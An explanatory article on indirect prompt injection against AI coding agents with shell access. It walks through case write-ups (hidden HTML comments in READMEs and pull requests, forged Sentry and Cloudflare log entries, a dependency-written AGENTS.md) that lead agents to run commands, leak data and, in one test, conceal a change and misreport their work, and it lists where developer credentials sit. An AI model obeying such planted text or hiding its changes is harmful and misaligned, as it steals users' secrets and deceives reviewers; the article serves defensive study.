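# Prompt injection against AI coding agents with shell access: how hidden instructions in web pages and documents reach local credentials

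## What is indirect prompt injection, and why does a coding agent fall for it?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, an AI system that reads text and continues it. The attacker writes instructions into material that the model will later read while working on someone else's task, such as a web page, a bug report or a file in a code project. If the model acts on them, the attacker has steered a system they never had access to. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept when companies were starting to connect chatbots to search engines and email.

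A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read files, run commands and repeat until a programming task is done. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Many run on the developer's own computer, where credentials, such as passwords, access tokens and the private keys to other machines, are often stored in ordinary files. The agents also have access to a shell, the operating system's command-line interface, which lets them do nearly anything the user may do. An injection against a chatbot produces harmful text, which the user can read and reject. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an injection against a coding agent can produce commands that run on the developer's machine. Such a command can find a credential and send it to a place the attacker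 can read, a step known as exfiltration.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. A program around it, called the harness, does everything else, such as opening files and starting other programs. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages the context, which is all the text the model receives when it generates its next step.

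*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's agent follows. The harness first assembles a prompt from the developer's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools. Software converts this text into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary, and the model produces more tokens in response. The software converts these back into text, which is either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a shell command. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer text. An agent could repeat this loop hundreds of times before it reports back.

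Each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a web page, or anything else a tool brings in, stays in the input at every later step. It stays until the conversation grows so long that the harness replaces the conversation with a condensed version.

A coding agent decides each step as it goes, based on what the previous step returned. In Anthropic's example, an agent asked to fix failing tests runs the tests, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. An agent that could not adapt this way would be of little use for programming, but adapting also gives anyone who can write text the agent reads some influence over what it does next.

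### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C traces the weakness to how developers build applications on language models. They combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the response as if a firm boundary had separated the two.

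In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to make a chatbot break its operator's rules or disclose its confidential instructions. The attack mostly affects the user's own session. Greshake and colleagues observed that researchers had so far assumed this arrangement, and they asked what would happen if the harmful text came from someone else. In one of their tests, text hidden from human visitors on a web page influenced Microsoft's Bing Chat when the user had the page open beside it. They also foresaw that an attacker could place instructions in code that a developer imports from a public repository, or in documentation that a model looks up.

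The user of an indirectly injected system is therefore a victim who asked for something ordinary and has no reason to suspect the answer. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has added hidden text to their CV instructing the model to approve it. The candidate can do this without an account on the recruiter's system.

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack more formally for coding agents. A developer gives the agent a coding task, a codebase and some external resources, such as a downloaded project template or a file of coding rules. The attacker can alter only the external resources and has no access to the developer's machine. The attack succeeds if the agent, while completing the task, executes terminal commands that the developer did not authorise. It fails if the agent ignores the planted text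 or refuses to run the command. The text need not be invisible. Several of the study's planted instructions were written in plain words in a rule file, on the reasonable assumption that developers do not read long files from the internet line by line.

### A schematic example

The following simplified sequence assumes that the developer has turned on auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent run commands without asking.

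1. A developer asks the agent to add a payment library to a web shop. The developer and the model both have this request in front of them. The attacker knows nothing of it.
2. The model proposes a tool call to open the library's online documentation, and the harness fetches the page. The developer sees a line in the agent's log saying so.
3. The page contains installation notes and also a passage that browsers do not display, in which the attacker asks coding assistants to carry out an extra "check" involving the user's access token. The attacker wrote it weeks ago. A developer who opened the page in a browser would see only the notes, while the model receives the notes and the passage as one continuous text.
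4. The model proposes a shell command that performs the "check". The command appears in the log, among dozens of others, and the developer may or may not look at it.
5. The harness runs the command under the developer's account. For the operating system this is routine: a program that the developer started is reading a file that the developer may read.
6. The command sends the token to an outside address in a web request. The attacker now sees the token, and this is the first sign they have that anyone took the bait.
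7. The agent goes on to install the library and reports that the payment page works. The developer sees a finished task.

Conventional attacks usually depend on a programming error, such as a missing check or a password in the wrong place. Here the browser, the harness and the operating system all worked as intended. The only failure was that the model treated a sentence on a web page as an instruction it had to obey. The split in step 3 between what the person reads and what the model reads also occurs on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. GitHub does not display comments written in a page's underlying markup, but most agents receive the raw text, including the comments. As Nakibly and Babo (2026) put it in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, a project's maintainer and the maintainer's agent read two different documents.

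### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the confused deputy, long before language models. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, could name a file to receive debugging notes. The company had separately given the compiler permission to write in its own home directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging notes, and the compiler used its own permission to write over the bills.

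The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the user could use that permission through the compiler although nobody had decided to allow it. Hardy wrote that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user who starts it and the company that installed it, and has no way to keep them apart. He added that the code for writing debugging notes was correct when it was written and became wrong when the company later gave the compiler an extra permission. Coding agents have a similar history. A model's tendency to follow instructions in a document did limited damage while the model could only write text, but it became dangerous once vendors connected the model to a shell.

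The agent in the schematic example has the developer's authority, including the right to read the token, but it follows instructions from a page that a stranger wrote. Whose agent a stranger can reach depends on the kind of text. Nakibly and Babo note that a project's maintainers write its README (the introductory file), which visitors' agents read, whereas anyone with an account can write an issue (a bug report or request), which the maintainers' own agents read. Issues are therefore closer to Hardy's story, because an outsider can use the maintainers' privileges by filing one.

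Hardy's remedy was for programs to hold "capabilities", tokens that both identify a file and authorise its use. The compiler would write its statistics with a capability from the company and its debugging notes with one from the user, and a user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it. This works because the compiler has separate pieces of code for the two jobs, so its programmer knows at each point whether it is writing for the company or the user. A language model has no such separation, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends that designers plan for the confusion instead of expecting to cure it.

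### Instructions and data in one stream

A coding agent falls for indirect prompt injection because the model receives system instructions, the developer's request, file contents and command output as a single sequence of tokens. Vendors insert special markers that assign a role to each part of the sequence. According to Bolin, Codex gives each item in its initial prompt one of four roles, listed here from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant. Tool output has its own label.

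Vendors have also specified what the labels should mean. OpenAI (2025) assigns each instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. An earlier version of the same rules, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, tells the model to assume that tool output contains untrusted data and to treat any instructions in it as information. Under that rule, the hidden passage in the schematic example should have had no effect. But the rule only describes how OpenAI wants the model to behave. It does not make the harness stop lower-authority text from influencing the next token, and an ordinary language model has no mechanism for doing so either. The model has learned in training to give weight to the labels, but it can fail to do so. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls role labels and similar markings useful engineering practice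 that does "not create a hard security boundary".

A model can mistakenly follow instructions in the text it is processing even when no attacker is involved. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a simulated email assistant on Phi-3-medium, a fairly small model from Microsoft. They told it never to act on requests found inside emails, then asked it to summarise some. One email, a friendly note from a colleague about a team event, asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model sent one.

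The same authors proposed a way to measure the problem. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a short probe *x*, an instruction unrelated to the task. Give the model *g* the probe once among its instructions and once among its data, and compare the two distributions of answers. The separation score is the expected difference between them:

sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

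where *D* is some measure of how unlike two distributions are. A model that merely glued its two inputs together would score zero, because the position of the probe would make no difference. In practice the researchers looked for a telltale word. One task was to judge whether a statement about a product launch was positive or negative, and the data ended with a request to name the term for a group of crows. A model that treats the request as data has no reason to write "murder". Phi-3 judged the statement negative and then supplied the word. None of the models in the study separated instructions from data well, and rewording the prompt or training them further either failed to help much or made them less useful. Those models are now old, and their scores say little about the current ones, but the definition still states clearly what a cure would have to achieve.

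*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines which role a model assigns to a piece of text internally, regardless of its label. The researchers wrapped neutral web passages in the markers for five different roles, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recover the role from the model's internal activity. Because each passage had the same wording under every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the probe to real user messages relabelled as tool output, which is where an injected command would appear. On the four models tested, the probe gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 per cent and "tool" no more than 20 per cent. The models appear to assign roles chiefly by how the text sounds, rather than by its label.

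Attacks also succeed more often when this confusion is stronger. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page in which the researchers had planted a request to send a file of secrets to an outside server. They kept the request constant and varied the text around it, which changed how strongly the model registered the request as the user's. The attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time when that signal was weakest and 70 per cent when it was strongest. A separate experiment with harmful chat requests supports the view that the confusion helps cause the attacks to succeed. When the researchers reworded the planted text to keep its argument but remove its imitation of a trusted role, the success rate fell from 61 per cent to 10 per cent.

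Ye and colleagues infer that models which resist an injection mostly do so by recognising a familiar type of attack, not by identifying where the text came from. This would explain why all but one of the models in their results ignored a plain fake command nearly every time but complied with a less familiar form of the same request. It is unclear how widely the finding applies. The four models they probed had between 20 and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the leading commercial systems, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, may represent roles more clearly.

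### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers have met a problem that looks the same in SQL, the language programs use to communicate with databases. A careless website builds an SQL command by pasting in whatever a visitor has typed, say a surname, and a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can make the database execute it. Attackers have exploited this for almost thirty years. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot and delivers the visitor's text separately to fill it. The database engine then never interprets that text as a command. Processors can provide comparable protection by marking regions of memory as not executable.

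David C argues that remedies for SQL injection work because a database engine handles instructions and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can tell it to treat a passage as data, or mark the passage off, but the model itself has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He concludes that prompt injection may never have the kind of complete remedy that SQL injection has, and that anyone who assumes otherwise will build systems that rely on a protection that does not exist.

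A model that only predicts tokens might still learn to respect where text came from, since models learn plenty of distinctions that nobody built into them. But nobody can guarantee that it has learned this one for every possible wording, whereas the design of a database engine guarantees that it will treat a surname as data. David C himself writes that a remedy "may" never come, and some researchers are trying to build the distinction into models. *ASIDE* (2025), for instance, alters the numerical representation of every data token before the model's first layer, so that data and instructions differ from the start even where the words are the same. The paper reports better separation on the measure of Zverev and colleagues, but this is still a matter of degree, unlike the separation in a parameterised query.

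### When following the file is the job

Even if a model could identify the source of every sentence, it would still have trouble deciding which instructions to follow, because developers want coding agents to follow instructions written by other people. These include the installation notes in a library's documentation, an issue that describes a bug and how to reproduce it, and an error message that names the command to run next. An agent that treated all of these only as information would have to keep asking the developer what to do. In the database case, a surname should never be run as a command, so a blanket rule against it blocks nothing useful.

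Instruction files show the problem most clearly. These are text files, with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a coding agent loads as guidance for a project, such as which naming conventions to use and how to run the tests. Claude Code adds the contents of CLAUDE.md files to the conversation alongside the user's own messages. This is appropriate if the developer wrote the file, but the file can also come with a project the developer copied from a stranger. Developers also share rule files online, and one public collection that Liu and colleagues drew on for their 2025 study had more than 33,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. An agent that obeys a harmful line in such a file is correct to identify it as an instruction, since the file is meant to hold instructions, but it has no way to tell that the wrong person put it there.

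Attackers therefore don't need dramatic language. The planted text in that study presented its commands as a debugging step that had to come before any other work. When the researchers used one such file to ask for the API keys in a codebase (passwords that programs use to identify themselves to online services), Cursor responded that it would find the keys and send them to an external server "for debugging purposes", and went ahead. To judge whether such a step belongs to the task, an agent has to understand what the developer would want, and no label on the text can settle that.

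### Hidden instructions and harmful code

A coding agent can also lose its user's credentials without the model following any instruction from an attacker. Suppose the developer asks the agent to install a library whose installation script contains ordinary malware. The script copies the access token when the agent runs it, and would do the same if a human typed the installation command. A flaw in the harness can have a similar result. Liu and colleagues cite a vulnerability in Claude Code that let a poisoned configuration file execute code before the developer had typed anything or seen a warning, so the attack did not require the model to read anything.

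The difference matters for defence because a model with perfect resistance to injection would still install the malicious library, and a scanner that looks for malicious code may miss instructions written in polite English. It also matters for the attacker, because an injected agent can improvise when a secret is not where the attacker expected, while malware that follows a fixed script fails. In one test by Liu and colleagues, planted instructions told an agent only to find cloud credentials. The agent began by searching the entire disk, recognised that this was slow, and narrowed the search to the user's home directory.

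Real attacks often combine injected instructions with malicious code. A planted sentence may induce the agent to run a script already in the repository, which then steals the credentials. If the agent has no direct access to the terminal, injected instructions can instead make it write harmful code into the project's source files, which the developer later runs during normal work. The combination seems to be usual in malicious agent skills, which are packaged sets of instructions that users download to teach an agent a new task. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from public registries and found that 91 per cent of those it confirmed as malicious combined prompt injection with conventional malware.

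## Where do the hidden instructions come from?

An attacker's instructions can reach a coding agent through almost anything it reads. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists malicious repositories, pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), the recorded history of earlier changes, instruction files, and responses from services connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. These entry points differ in who can write to them and whose agent reads them. The table starts with the ones a stranger can most easily write to.

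| Entry point | Who can write to it | Whose agent reads it | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and documentation | The site's owner, and anyone the site allows to post | Any developer's | While looking up how something works |
| Issues, pull requests and comments | On a public project, anyone with an account | Mainly the maintainers' | While sorting bug reports, reviewing changes or fixing a bug |
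| Results from MCP services | Anyone who can get data into the service, sometimes without an account | Those of the organisation that uses the service | While querying the service |
| Package output and error messages | The package's author, and anyone whose input ends up in an error message | Those of developers who install or run the software | After running a command |
| README files | The project's maintainers | Visitors' | When starting to use the project |
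| Instruction files | The project's maintainers, authors of shared rule files, and any program that can write to the project folder | Those of everyone who works on the project with an agent | Usually at the start of a task |
| Descriptions of MCP tools | The operator of the MCP server | Every agent connected to the server | When the harness lists the available tools |

### Who writes and whose agent reads

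Agents that read issues for a project's maintainers often hold tokens that can change the project. A README reaches far more people, but Nakibly and Babo point out that an attack through one requires a maintainer willing to attack the project's own users. An attacker who has taken over a maintainer's account could also attack users this way.

An issue or pull request may contain text that the account posting it did not write. Many projects have templates for these posts, and GitHub copies the template into every new one, including any notes that the page does not display. A contributor's agent that fills in the template therefore reads text from the maintainers, whereas usually a maintainer's agent reads text from contributors. Most of this text is harmless. The OpenHands projects, for example, use it to tell agents not to edit a section that a human has to complete.

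An MCP service can also deliver instructions through its results or its tool descriptions. The results contain whatever other people have put into the service. The service's operator supplies the tool descriptions, which explain to the model what each tool does and how to call it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* notes that an operator can change a description without changing the tool's name or the summary users see. Because the harness includes the list of tools in the prompt, a harmful description can influence the model even if the agent never calls that tool.

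### Hiding text from people

People read most of these texts too, so attackers often hide their instructions from them. They usually use an HTML comment, a note in the page's markup that isn't displayed, which works on GitHub and almost any other site. Of the 107 popular repositories in which Nakibly and Babo found README text aimed at AI agents and hidden from people, 105 used HTML comments. They attribute this to comments being easy to write, with no special characters or styling, and inconspicuous, because projects already use them for templates and for notes that automated tools store for later use. Microsoft (2026) observed someone hiding instructions this way in an issue on a copy of a major open-source documentation project, apparently to test which attacks worked there.

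Attackers can also hide instructions in invisible characters, on GitHub and elsewhere. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in computer text, includes some characters with no visible shape. One group, the tag characters, corresponds to the English alphabet, so an attacker can use it to spell out a message that people can't see. Zero-width characters can encode data in a similar way, and other characters change the direction of writing, so that a person sees the text in a different order from the one the model receives. Security researchers have often demonstrated such attacks, but they seem to be rare in practice. Nakibly and Babo examined all 1,797 passages of invisible Unicode that they found in two million READMEs. Almost all had an ordinary purpose, such as displaying emoji or writing Persian correctly. Only one was an instruction to agents reading the README,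 which was to praise a certain contributor's work.

A third method is to give the text the same colour as the background. GitHub lets users write mathematical formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language that can also set colours, and white text in a formula is invisible on a white page. A reader using GitHub's dark theme would presumably see it.

CSS, the language that controls a web page's appearance, can hide an element or shrink its text to nothing. GitHub removes such styling, so the hidden text becomes visible on its pages. But package registries, documentation sites and code editor previews may keep the styling when they display the same README, in which case a developer reading it there would not see the text. Attackers control all the styling on their own websites.

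Attackers can also put instructions in the text of an image. GitHub displays the image, so the text is visible, but a person may miss small or faint lettering, and a scanner that searches text files will not find it. The method works only if the harness passes the image to a model that accepts images. Nakibly and Babo's detector looked only for hidden text, so their counts do not measure how often attackers use images.

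Some attackers also encode the hidden instructions to get them past filters that look for suspicious wording. Attackers on GitHub typically put the hidden passage after a believable bug report or typo fix, so that a maintainer who checks the post finds nothing odd.

### A hidden comment in Azure DevOps

In July 2026 Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, showed that a hidden comment could make an AI agent leak data during a code review. The attack targeted Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code, running automated jobs and tracking work. Microsoft provides an MCP server that lets an agent do all of this with its user's permissions. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes the attack.

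An attacker who contributed to one project opened an ordinary-looking pull request and hid instructions in an HTML comment in its description. The reviewer did not see the comment and asked an agent to review the change. The MCP server gave the agent the full description, including the comment. The agent followed the instructions. It started an automated job in a different project, opened a confidential wiki page that the attacker had no right to read, and posted the contents as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker could read them. Manifold says that the same access extends to source code and stored secrets, though its demonstration took only the wiki page.

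This is another confused deputy problem, but this one misuses the reviewer's access rather than the compiler's. The agent left the data on a page that both it and the attacker could open, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive it, and a rule against sending data to unknown addresses would not have stopped the attack.

Microsoft had already added a defence called spotlighting to the same server. It puts markers around outside text so that the model can tell that text apart from its instructions. The tools that fetch wiki pages and build logs used it, but the tool that fetches a pull request, whose text a contributor writes directly, did not. The Hacker News checked the source code on July 21 and found the gap still open. Closing it would make the attack less likely to work but would not rule it out, because the model may still ignore the markers. The omission shows how easily developers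 can miss an entry point when they have to add a defence to each tool separately.

For the attack to work, the attacker must be able to open a pull request, which on a company's private project probably means being a colleague or contractor. The reviewer must have access that the attacker lacks, which Manifold considers normal because reviewers are often more senior. The agent must also be free to use its tools without asking. Manifold tested with auto-approve on, and a reviewer who had to confirm each step might well have wondered why a code review was starting a job in an unrelated project. The researchers reproduced the attack with both GitHub's Copilot CLI and Claude Code, so the weakness is not limited to one agent. We can't tell from the demonstration how reliably the attack would work against other reviewers and other requests.

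### False error reports through Sentry

A harness can remove HTML comments from a text before the model reads it, and Nakibly and Babo report that GitHub does this for its Copilot cloud agent. Removing comments does not stop an attacker who writes visible text that looks like a normal part of the work, as in the shared rule files that Liu and colleagues tested.

In June 2026 the security company Tenet Security described such an attack and named it "agentjacking". The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps for their developers. To send these reports, a website needs a key called a DSN, which lets its holder submit reports but not read them. Sentry intends the key to be public, and anyone can find it in the code a website sends to visitors' browsers.

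Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes the steps. The attacker copies the key from a website and uses it to submit a false error report, formatted so that part of it looks like Sentry's own advice when the agent receives it through MCP. When a developer later asks the agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry, the agent fetches the report and finds a command under the heading "Resolution" that supposedly fixes the problem. The agent runs the command, which downloads a package from a public registry and executes it with the developer's privileges.

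Tenet used its own test package. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the test showed that an attacker could run code on the developer's machine, and a malicious package could have exposed cloud keys, GitHub tokens and SSH keys. The exposure is an inference, but a safe one. An attack with a malicious package would combine planted text with conventional malware, as many malicious agent skills do.

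Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports 2,388 exposed organisations, meaning those whose keys would let an attacker submit a false report. This figure does not measure how many of them use a coding agent connected to Sentry, or how many of those agents would run the command. The keys are public by design, so one would expect to find many of them.

Tenet also claims an 85 per cent success rate against Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but accounts differ on what it measured. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes the figure to controlled tests, while Infosecurity Magazine links it to more than 100 real-world targets. Hackread reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran the test package, but Tenet Security describes the 100 or more agents as part of "controlled testing". None of the three news reports gives the number of attempts or mentions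 whether the developers had auto-approve on, so the rate is hard to compare with others. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in both figures and in its conclusion that only a check at the agent's runtime can catch the attack.

The mechanism does not depend on these figures. Sentry accepts reports from anyone with the public key, and its MCP server passes them to agents in a form that resembles Sentry's own guidance. According to The Next Web, agents ran the code even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but called a fix at the root "technically not defensible". It instead added a filter for one specific piece of text from the demonstration, which an attacker could avoid by using different words. Sentry's argument is reasonable, though, because an error report has to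 include outside text to record what happened on somebody else's computer, and Sentry can't know what an agent will do with that text.

Other monitoring services have the same weakness. *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, in Infosecurity Magazine, describes a follow-up that Tenet presented in August 2026. Cloudflare, which filters web traffic for other companies' sites, keeps a word-for-word record of the requests its firewall blocks. An attacker can put instructions in a request that is certain to be blocked, then wait for an analyst to ask an agent to review the log. In the demonstration, the agent then changed the targeted company's internet address records so that its web traffic and email went to the attacker. Tenet reports that this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. Tenet also planted false alerts in Datadog, another monitoring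 service, using a key that companies often leave public.

In another test, the false report first went to Seer, Sentry's own AI system. Seer presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion, and the coding agent trusted it. Text that passes through a second model can lose the signs of where it came from, which makes it even harder for the agent to judge.

Infosecurity Magazine also reports Tenet's claim that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are vulnerable. Alongside the claim, it reports that 42 per cent use Cloudflare and 48 per cent use Datadog. If the claim rests on these figures, it reflects how many companies use these services rather than how many have an agent that an attacker could steer.

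### An instruction file that a dependency wrote

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the harmful instruction file was created only after the agent had started work. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, wrote a small Go program that printed "Hello, World!" and a malicious library for it to use. A library that a program needs to run is called a dependency, and developers routinely install dependencies from strangers.

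The team asked OpenAI's Codex to change the greeting, and Codex began in an isolated environment without internet access. When the build process ran the library, the library checked whether it was inside Codex. On an ordinary computer it would have done nothing further, which would make the attack harder for a developer to discover. Inside Codex, it wrote a new AGENTS.md file into the project.

According to the file, its instructions took priority over anything the user had asked for. They told the agent to put a five-minute delay at the start of the program, ignore the requested change, and describe its work as if it had changed the greeting. Codex inserted the delay and added a code comment asking any AI system that summarised the pull request not to mention the delay. A reviewer who relied on such a summary could have approved the delay unknowingly, although anyone who read the changed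 code would have seen it.

According to NVIDIA, OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. This is largely right for theft of credentials from the agent's environment, because the library was already running code there and could read any secrets available to it. Asking the agent to find them would only have added a step that might fail. NVIDIA calls the attacker's existing ability to run code the key prerequisite, and the test stole no credentials.

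The reply is less convincing about code that leaves the environment. The library could have altered the source files directly, but Codex might have noticed the unexplained change and undone it or mentioned it in the summary. With the instruction file, Codex made the change itself, under instructions to conceal it. Without internet access, the library could not have sent data out on its own, but a pull request is meant to leave the environment. If the developer accepts it, the altered code may later run on machines that hold more valuable credentials. A delay does little harm there, but an attacker could instead ask for code that collects those credentials.

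OpenAI's argument also covers only instruction files that malicious code has planted. An attacker can get a file into a project through an accepted pull request, or into a popular collection of shared rules, without running any code beforehand. The injection may then be what first lets them run code.

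## What does shell access add to the agent's reach?

The Azure DevOps attack worked because the reviewer's agent could open a wiki page that the attacker could not. An agent with a shell can usually reach far more, because its commands normally run with all the developer's permissions.

When a person starts a program, the operating system runs it under that person's account and checks that account against a file's permissions whenever the program tries to open the file. Any program that it starts runs under the same account. A coding agent's harness therefore runs as the developer, and so do the shell it opens and every command in that shell. The model has no account of its own on the machine, so the operating system treats an injected command exactly like one the developer typed. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen writes that Codex by default runs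 with a real user's permissions, "meaning it can do everything the user can do".

The agent also inherits the limits on those permissions. Changing system-wide settings usually requires an administrator's password, and macOS requires the user's approval before a program opens certain personal folders, such as Documents. Credentials rarely have such protection because the developer's tools need to open them many times a day.

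Vendors could run the agent's commands under a separate account. OpenAI's Codex does this on Windows, where it creates its own user accounts, mainly so that the firewall can block the agent's commands without blocking the developer's. Windows normally stops one user from reading another's profile folder, which would also have kept the agent out of the developer's personal files. But many ordinary tasks would then have failed, so OpenAI gave the new accounts read access to the developer's profile folder. The agent's commands can therefore still read much of what the developer can.

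### Where the credentials are

Development tools log in to many services, so they save credentials in standard places to spare developers from typing a password each time. *Codex CLI Filesystem Security* (Vaughan, 2026) lists .env files, the private SSH key and the AWS credentials file as files that an agent could read into its context. Anthropic also includes browser profiles and command history among the sensitive stores whose contents Claude Code should not publish without explicit permission. The table lists other common places.

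| Place | What it may hold | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Keys and tokens loaded for the current session | Use the project's online services and databases |
| .env files | The same kinds of secret, saved in the project folder | The same, possibly including the live version of the product |
| SSH folder | Private keys | Log in to other machines, or change code on GitHub |
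| Cloud configuration | Access keys or temporary login tokens | Read stored data and start or delete servers in the company's account |
| Package-registry configuration | Publishing tokens | Release a harmful version of the developer's packages |
| Browser profile | Session cookies and saved passwords | Enter websites where the developer is already logged in |
| Command history | Passwords typed as part of a command, and server names | Use the passwords, or learn where to look next |
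| The agent's own settings folder | The agent's login token | Use the developer's AI account |

Because these places are standard, an attacker can ask for "the SSH key" without knowing anything about the particular developer.

Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts and passes on to any program it starts. If a developer loads a database password as an environment variable in a terminal and then starts an agent there, the agent's commands may receive the password too, unless the harness removes it. This can happen even if the password isn't stored in any file.

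A .env file is harder to keep from the agent because the project's software often can't run without it. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user, the default rules let the agent read the file and send a credential to the service it belongs to. The second model has to judge whether the credential and the service match.

### Plain files and keychains

Many of these credentials are in plain files. File permissions can keep out other users of the computer, but not an agent whose commands run as the file's owner. Some coding agents store their own login tokens this way. Claude Code keeps its credentials in the macOS Keychain where it can, but on Linux it uses a file that only the user's account may open, and on Windows a file with the same protection as the user's profile folder. According to OpenAI, Codex also saves its login in a file by default but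 can use the operating system's keyring instead.

A keychain, or keyring, stores secrets in encrypted form, so opening the underlying file reveals nothing useful. A program has to request the secret from the keychain service, which may require the user's password or check which program is making the request. This can prevent a command that only copies files from obtaining the secrets.

How much protection remains depends on when the store unlocks. Many keychains unlock when the user logs in and stay open for the whole session. The user may also have told the keychain to trust a certain program, and an agent that runs that program gets the same access. SSH keys have a similar weakness. A developer can encrypt a private key with a passphrase, which makes a stolen copy of the file useless without the passphrase. But to avoid retyping it, many developers let a background program hold the unlocked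 key.

An agent can also use a credential without reading it. When Git, the standard program for managing versions of code, sends changes to GitHub, it can fetch the password from the keychain. An agent following injected instructions could therefore change any project the developer can change, though the attacker would not get a copy of the password to use later.

### Why a rule on the file tool need not bind the shell

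A developer can forbid Claude Code from reading a particular file. This works well for the harness's own file-reading tool, because the model has to name the file and the harness checks that name against the rules before opening it. With a shell command, the harness only passes on a line of text, and the program that the shell starts determines which files it opens.

Many programs can open the same file, including editors, search tools, backup programs and a short script the agent has just written. A command can also open a file without naming it. For example, when the agent runs a project's tests, the test program may load the .env file for its settings. The harness can't detect this from the command, and no method can predict which files every possible program will open.

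Claude Code applies the developer's file rules to the most common shell commands for reading files. But according to the documentation, the rules do not cover commands that read files without naming them, or scripts that open files themselves. Rules that block a particular command can also miss cases, because they match the command as the model usually writes it. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, restricting Claude Code's separate tool for fetching web pages does not limit which addresses a shell command can contact.

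Shell commands can also reach files outside the project folder. In Manual mode, where the developer approves actions individually, Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder in which it started. Anthropic describes this boundary as a permission prompt, and notes that a command the developer approves can still write anywhere the developer's account can. Claude Code runs a built-in list of read-only commands without asking; these show a file's contents, list folders or search text. A separate setting changes how it treats these commands outside the project, which implies that by default they are not limited to the project's files.

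A limit that the operating system enforces applies however a command is written. In Codex, programs such as Git and test runners inherit the restrictions on the command that started them, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes an optional profile, still in beta, that lets a developer make the SSH folder or all .env files unreadable to commands in the sandbox. Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but the developer has to turn it on. According to University of Vermont guidance, it restricts shell commands and the programs they start, but not the built-in file-reading tool. A developer who wants to protect a file therefore has to block access through both shell commands and the file-reading tool.

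### Permission modes and defaults

A harness also needs a rule for when to ask the developer for approval. The most cautious rule is to ask before every command. With an allow-list, the developer approves certain kinds of command in advance, and the harness either asks about the rest or refuses them. With auto-approve, the harness runs every command without asking. Products combine these rules, and Claude Code and Codex now also offer an option in which an AI reviewer handles some or all of the approvals.

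Asking for approval every time gives the developer the most control but interrupts the work. Wiesen writes that before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give the agent full access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warns that developers who constantly click "approve" may stop paying attention to what they approve.

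If a developer approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code usually saves a rule that applies to all later sessions in the same repository. The developer approves the command with one task in mind, but the rule still applies when the agent later reads hostile content. A stricter mode refuses everything that would otherwise need approval. The bypassPermissions mode skips nearly all checks, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments where the agent can't do damage.

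In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* still described auto mode as a research preview, and Claude Code's standard mode asked the developer for permission. Current versions start in auto mode by default when opened in a terminal or VS Code, unless the developer or their organisation has set another mode or a technical restriction prevents it.

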